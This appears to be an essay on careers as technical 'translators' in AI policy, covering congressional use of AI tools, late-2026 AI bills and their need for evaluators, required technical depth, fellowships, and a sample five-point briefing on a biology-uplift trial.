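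There is little evidence on how legislative staff use AI tools, and it concerns access more than results. In *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Aubrey Wilson (2026) told a House subcommittee in March that the House was steadily rolling out Microsoft's Copilot assistant and that official training had begun in February. In every session Wilson had taught there, staff said they felt behind, unsure what the rules allowed and overwhelmed about how to start. Approval of a new tool could take more than a year. Wilson works for the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that trains congressional staff in AI, and was asking for money for a new office to support them.

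The Congressional Research Service has moved carefully with AI. Its parent institution, the Library of Congress, told the same subcommittee that the service couldn't accept a single invented fact or bad citation. Wilson replied that no AI system can meet that standard, and noted that the service had tested AI on bill summaries for years and still had thousands of unsummarized bills. The service demonstrated a text analysis program in June, according to the Congressional Data Coalition's *Legislative Data Update* (2026). None of this shows how often staffers now ask a chatbot questions they would once have asked a person.

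Chatbots are less likely to replace the parts of translation that depend on knowing what the policymaker has to decide. A staffer who asks one to look for loopholes in the 2022 rule might well learn that a manufacturer could slow a chip's connections, but might not learn this by asking only for a summary. Kosar wants someone who can help legislators understand "what they're not being told", and a person who has followed a bill for months is well placed to do that. Some chatbots also come from companies that the rules would regulate, so officials have the same reason to be cautious with them as with a company's lobbyist.

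General introductions to AI are therefore probably losing value, but people who know what an official has to decide and can check a chatbot's answer may be as hard to find as before. Khan makes a similar point to people who use AI to write their fellowship applications, telling them that everybody has the same models, which draw on the same information.

### Demand from the bills of late 2026

The SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act, all before Congress, would create more of this work. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

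Most of the new posts would be for people who test models. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, while the other two bills would rely on independent organisations. But the SAFE AI Act would give the power to block a release to the Commerce Secretary, who is unlikely to be able to interpret the test results without help. Someone would have to explain to the Secretary what a failed test means, how sure the evaluators are and what a delay would achieve.

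The same bill would let the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities. Officials would have to choose a measure of capability that companies couldn't easily get around, much as the drafters of the chip rule had to choose a measure of performance. That choice would call for translators, but most of the bill's provisions wouldn't take effect for 18 months. Testers are needed sooner, because a White House body called the SI Force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

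The government may not be able to fill its posts. Discussing a different proposal for testing models before release, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that such a requirement could be enforced only to the extent that the center had the staff and tools to keep up with every release. The evaluators it needs could earn far more at the companies they would be testing. Unless Congress raises their pay, as Britain did for its AI Security Institute, a new law could create posts faster than the government can fill them with experts.

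## How much technical knowledge does a translator need, and how is the skill built?

Many more people could become translators if the work required a bachelor's degree in computer science rather than years of research. 80,000 Hours leans towards the lower requirement. It has told readers that even the bachelor's degree is highly valued in Washington, and it says that advising officials on technical questions takes less expertise than many people think. But it still expects people in almost any technical governance job to be able to program and follow machine learning papers, with exceptions in some roles for those who have substantial skills in another relevant area.

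TechCongress is less strict about degrees. According to its *Application & Fellowship Resources*, fellows don't necessarily need formal technical training, but they must understand how technology works and be able to explain complicated ideas. "Tech-translation" is one of the selection criteria. All fellows so far have had professional experience building technology, analysing it or carrying out technology policy.

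Jamie B, a former machine learning engineer, writes in *Jamie B's quick takes* that AI governance does "not really" require a technical background. Jamie B thinks it is more useful to know how AI companies train, test and release models, how their engineers think and where those engineers get their news, none of which an online course teaches. Jamie B admits to offering little argument for this. A former engineer may also forget how much of that knowledge came from doing technical work.

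Several well-known translators did not study computer science but had other technical or quantitative experience. Clark has a background in the humanities and was a reporter at Bloomberg before he joined OpenAI, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact* (2025). As a journalist, he wrote about databases. Matheny trained in economics and public health, and Toner in chemical engineering, all fields that use a good deal of mathematics.

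Three successes are also weak evidence of a newcomer's chances. People who tried the same route and gave up don't get interviewed about it, so their number is unknown. Clark, Matheny and Toner started when the field was small and they had few experts to compete with.

### Where shallow knowledge fails

Sometimes one basic technical fact is enough to change a policymaker's view. *Techies Wanted*, an essay urging people with technical training to consider AI policy, relays a story about an influential policymaker who did not know how cheap fine-tuning is. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further to change its behaviour, and it takes a small fraction of the computing power used in the original training. Anyone who can download a model can therefore remove its safeguards at low cost. After learning this, the policymaker reportedly came to favour restricting the open release of some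 models.

The story is second-hand, but it is a believable example of what someone with an introductory course could contribute. The policymaker's next questions would be harder, such as which models the restriction should cover and whether a developer could build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. An honest translator with only the introductory course would have to ask someone else.

Lennart Heim, who researches computing power and AI policy, argues for deeper technical knowledge. His *Day 2 Opening Remarks* (2025) describes technical governance as measuring what is happening in AI, using those measurements to design better policies, and building tools to carry the policies out, such as ways to verify where chips are. He started by measuring how much computing power companies used to train AI systems, and found that it was doubling every six months. At that rate, if a law covered only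 models trained with ten times as much computing power as today's largest, the largest model would reach the threshold in about 20 months. A translator who knows only that models are getting bigger, and not how fast, couldn't warn the law's drafters how soon it would apply.

Heim's example of a damaging misunderstanding is the reaction to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a strong model in early 2025 and reported using only about 2,000 chips. People remembered Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, talking about having 100,000. Some concluded that computing power, and therefore export controls, no longer mattered. Heim thinks they were wrong, though he admits he may be biased because he works on computing power.

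The comparison is flawed because it sets the chips used for a single training run against a company's whole stock, which also has to serve customers and run experiments. It also overlooks that a method for getting more out of each chip is also useful to a company with fifty times as many. Both figures could be accurate, so checking them would not reveal the mistake. A translator has to know what each figure counts, and people with shallow knowledge often don't know to ask.

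Some tasks also require people who can do the technical work themselves, and skill at explaining can't substitute for that ability. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel and Bucknall, 2024) lists designing mechanisms to enforce rules and assessing whether a proposed policy would work among such tasks. The talk *An Overview of Technical AI Governance* calls turning policy aims into technical specifications "operationalization", which is what the drafters of the 2022 chip rule had to do. *Techies Wanted* lists programming, experience with language models and experimental design among the useful skills for testing models, and chip design and cryptography among those for building controls into hardware.

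### How CSET combined explainers and experts

In 2019 CSET did not expect every analyst to have this depth. Toner told Wiblin and Harris that its data scientists understood machine learning better than many of the analysts who led its research projects. CSET wanted to hire a full-time fellow who was "really deep in the foundations of machine learning research" to advise them. It also asked two non-resident fellows at leading AI labs whether its work made sense or contained any "silly mistakes".

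Expert review works well for a report, because an expert can check it before anyone else reads it. It helps less in a meeting, when an official asks something unexpected and the analyst has to answer at once. A paper on regulating AI labs also needs a second reviewer from outside the labs.

CSET later looked for one person who could do more of both the research and the explaining. Its *Research or Senior Fellow* (2025) advertised a post leading research on the most advanced AI systems, at $100,000 to $190,000 a year. CSET wanted someone who could distil complex findings for policymakers and brief them in person, but still expected the fellow to work closely with its data team.

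Much of the disagreement about depth comes from people having different tasks in mind. The table synthesizes the sources above, and its boundaries are approximate.

| Task | Depth needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a concept | The basics of how companies train and test models, plus regular use of them | Why fine-tuning is cheap |
| Assess a claim | Enough statistics and machine learning to question a paper's methods, plus an expert to consult | Whether DeepSeek's model made chips unimportant |
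| Draft a rule | Detailed knowledge of the technology in question, plus engineers who look for loopholes | Where to set a chip threshold |
| Run a test | Programming, experimental design and often a specialist subject | Whether a model can help with a cyberattack |

A translator who mostly explains concepts will still have to assess claims, because officials ask about whatever is in the news. The level of knowledge in the second row is probably a sensible minimum for full-time work.

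### Learning policy from a technical background

In 2019, Toner advised people to learn the basics of machine learning and then "marinate" in the national security world until they understand how people there think. Someone with a technical background can mostly skip the first step. She recommended military history, current operations and policy, and cybersecurity, which had more jobs than AI did at the time.

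Engineers get frustrated when people in Washington talk vaguely about "AI". Toner pointed out that officials get just as frustrated when an outsider announces what "the State Department" should do. Officials need suggestions about a particular procedure that somebody has the power to change. For example, when CSET worked on how to attract AI researchers, it looked at the conditions on specific visas and the route from student status to permanent residence. Toner also advised finding out who has to approve a document and what each of those people wants.

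She suggested graduate school and summer internships in Washington as ways into the field. The internships can be dull, with a lot of note-taking at events, but interns meet people and see how things work. She thought anyone serious about the field would need some kind of graduate degree, and was about to begin a master's in security studies herself. She said she had never worked in the US government, so her advice about succeeding there came from watching others.

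### Learning AI from a policy background

For a policy person, the first half of Toner's advice matters more, and she suggested an online course on the technical details of machine learning. Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, recommends starting with the systems themselves (Brundage, 2024). He dislikes the label "non-technical" because it treats a set of learnable skills as a fixed trait. He lists jargon, mathematics, some coding, the research literature and a sense of which problems are easy or hard. He thinks the most important skill is an intuitive grasp of what current AI can do, which comes from a lot of experimenting. For example, someone who asks a model the same question twenty times and gets several different answers will understand why a single test result can mislead.

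Brundage expects diminishing returns from each skill. A staffer who has never written code would gain a lot from learning to install a tool and send requests to a model from a short program, but much less from becoming a good programmer. He also notes that AI keeps changing how much skill a task takes, which is another reason to keep experimenting.

80,000 Hours recommends a selective AI governance course by BlueDot Impact, a training organisation. The course takes six days full time, or longer part time alongside a job. Jamie B's point about AI companies suggests that it would also be useful to talk to engineers about how they decide a model is ready for release.

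### Writing as practice and as evidence

Brundage calls written work the "currency" of AI policy careers. He gives a lot of weight to what candidates have written because no degree would assure him that they could add value. He recommends a mix of short and long pieces, including book reviews and comments on recent papers. Short pieces bring feedback sooner and are easier to publish while a decision is still open, which matters because even a month's delay may make a paper less useful.

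Clark told 80,000 Hours that people should start newsletters for staffers, each covering a "tightly scoped domain", and mentioned existing ones on AI in Europe and India. Writing a newsletter makes people test their own understanding and introduces them to those they may want to work with. A narrow scope matters more now that staffers can get a general summary of AI news from a chatbot. A monthly note on, say, what new research means for chip export rules would be harder for a chatbot to replace.

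Published work helps more with some applications than others. TechCongress removes names from applications in its first round of review, and asks applicants not to send their papers because it doesn't have time to read them all. Applicants must write a technology policy memo instead, so having written a well-known newsletter would help mainly as practice.

Beginners may need the practice. Brundage's impression in 2024 was that junior AI policy jobs had too many applicants, while senior researchers who could supervise others were scarce. He had no data, but the competition for fellowship places fits his impression.

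### Courses and fellowships in late 2026

The main Washington fellowships were still running in 2026, but most had closed their latest application rounds by December. TechCongress accepts US citizens and people who qualify for DACA, a programme that protects some immigrants who arrived as children. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) places scientists across government for a year. According to the University of Chicago, AAAS applicants need US citizenship and either a science doctorate or a master's in engineering. Vanderbilt University's *STPF Application Is Now Open* (2025) announced a new AI group within the AAAS programme for fellows in the legislative branch.

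Some programmes suit people who already work in policy. Georgetown University's *Congressional Technology & Policy Fellowship* is for current congressional staffers of both parties. Horizon's online Career Accelerator is open to experienced policy professionals who want to move into AI, academics, and people changing careers (La Follette School of Public Affairs, *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator*, 2026). The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, offers a three-month fellowship that people can do remotely (Opportunities for Youth, 2026).

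| Programme | Who can apply | Latest round |
|---|---|---|
| TechCongress | US citizens and DACA-eligible people with two or more years' work, or a recent graduate degree | 2027 closed; 2028 opens in summer 2027 |
| Horizon Fellowship | Students to senior professionals; no policy experience needed | 2027 closed on 30 August 2026 |
| AAAS | US citizens with a science doctorate or engineering master's | 2026–27 opened in September 2025 |
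| Georgetown | Congressional staffers | Spring 2027 due to open in autumn 2026 |
| Horizon Career Accelerator | Career changers, academics and policy professionals | September to May; closed on 21 June 2026 |
| IAPS | Undergraduates to senior experts | June to August 2026 |

Horizon and TechCongress both apparently assume that technical people need more help with government than with technology. Before its fellows start, Horizon trains them part time for about three months in how the federal government works, policy analysis and memo writing. TechCongress spends part of a three-week orientation on legislative procedure, memos and oversight letters.

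Horizon says that more than 90% of its former fellows went on to full-time work in policy or government. TechCongress says roughly a third of its fellows stay in government, a third go to think tanks or other civil society groups, and a third return to industry in jobs closer to policy. Both select their fellows carefully, so many of these people might have found policy work anyway.

### A five-sentence briefing

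Anyone can practise translation without a fellowship by explaining what a recent paper means for a decision it might affect. Suppose a member of Congress must decide whether to keep a clause in a bill requiring AI companies to test whether new models could help people make biological weapons. The member has heard that a study found AI "doesn't help", and asks a staffer whether the clause is still needed.

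Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models of mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. The best models already outperformed experts on written tests of planning and troubleshooting experiments, but few researchers had studied whether this would help a beginner at the bench. The staffer might write:

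1. AI models from mid-2025 did not clearly help beginners complete a core set of laboratory biology tasks in a trial with 153 people.
2. It is the largest public trial of its kind, and better evidence of what beginners can do in practice than written tests of the models.
3. It does not rule out a modest benefit, because a trial of this size can easily miss one.
4. It also leaves open how much today's stronger models would help, and how much AI helps trained biologists.
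5. The result is a good reason to have companies test models with real people as well as written questions, but a weak reason to drop the clause.

The briefing includes the number of participants, their inexperience, the laboratory setting and the age of the models, because each affects how far the result applies to the bill. It leaves out that the researchers registered their analysis plan before they knew who had received AI help. Registering the plan makes the result more trustworthy, because it stopped them from choosing whichever analysis looked best, but it wouldn't change the member's decision. The staffer should still know about it in case someone challenges the study.

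The main hedge is "did not clearly help". The paper's "no significant difference" is correct, but many readers would take it to mean "no large difference", when it means that chance could plausibly explain the gap. In an invented example, if 8 of 76 people finished without AI and 12 of 77 finished with it, the success rate would rise from about 11% to 16%, or by nearly half. But chance alone would produce a gap at least that big about a third of the time, so that trial would also report no significant difference.

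The last sentence is the easiest to dispute. Another staffer who worried more about the cost of testing might read the same trial as a reason to narrow the clause, so the member should be told that this part is a judgement. The staffer should also ask the researchers how large a benefit the trial could have detected and how closely its tasks resemble the hardest steps in making a weapon. The staffer needs only some statistics to understand the first answer, but would need a biologist's help to judge the second.
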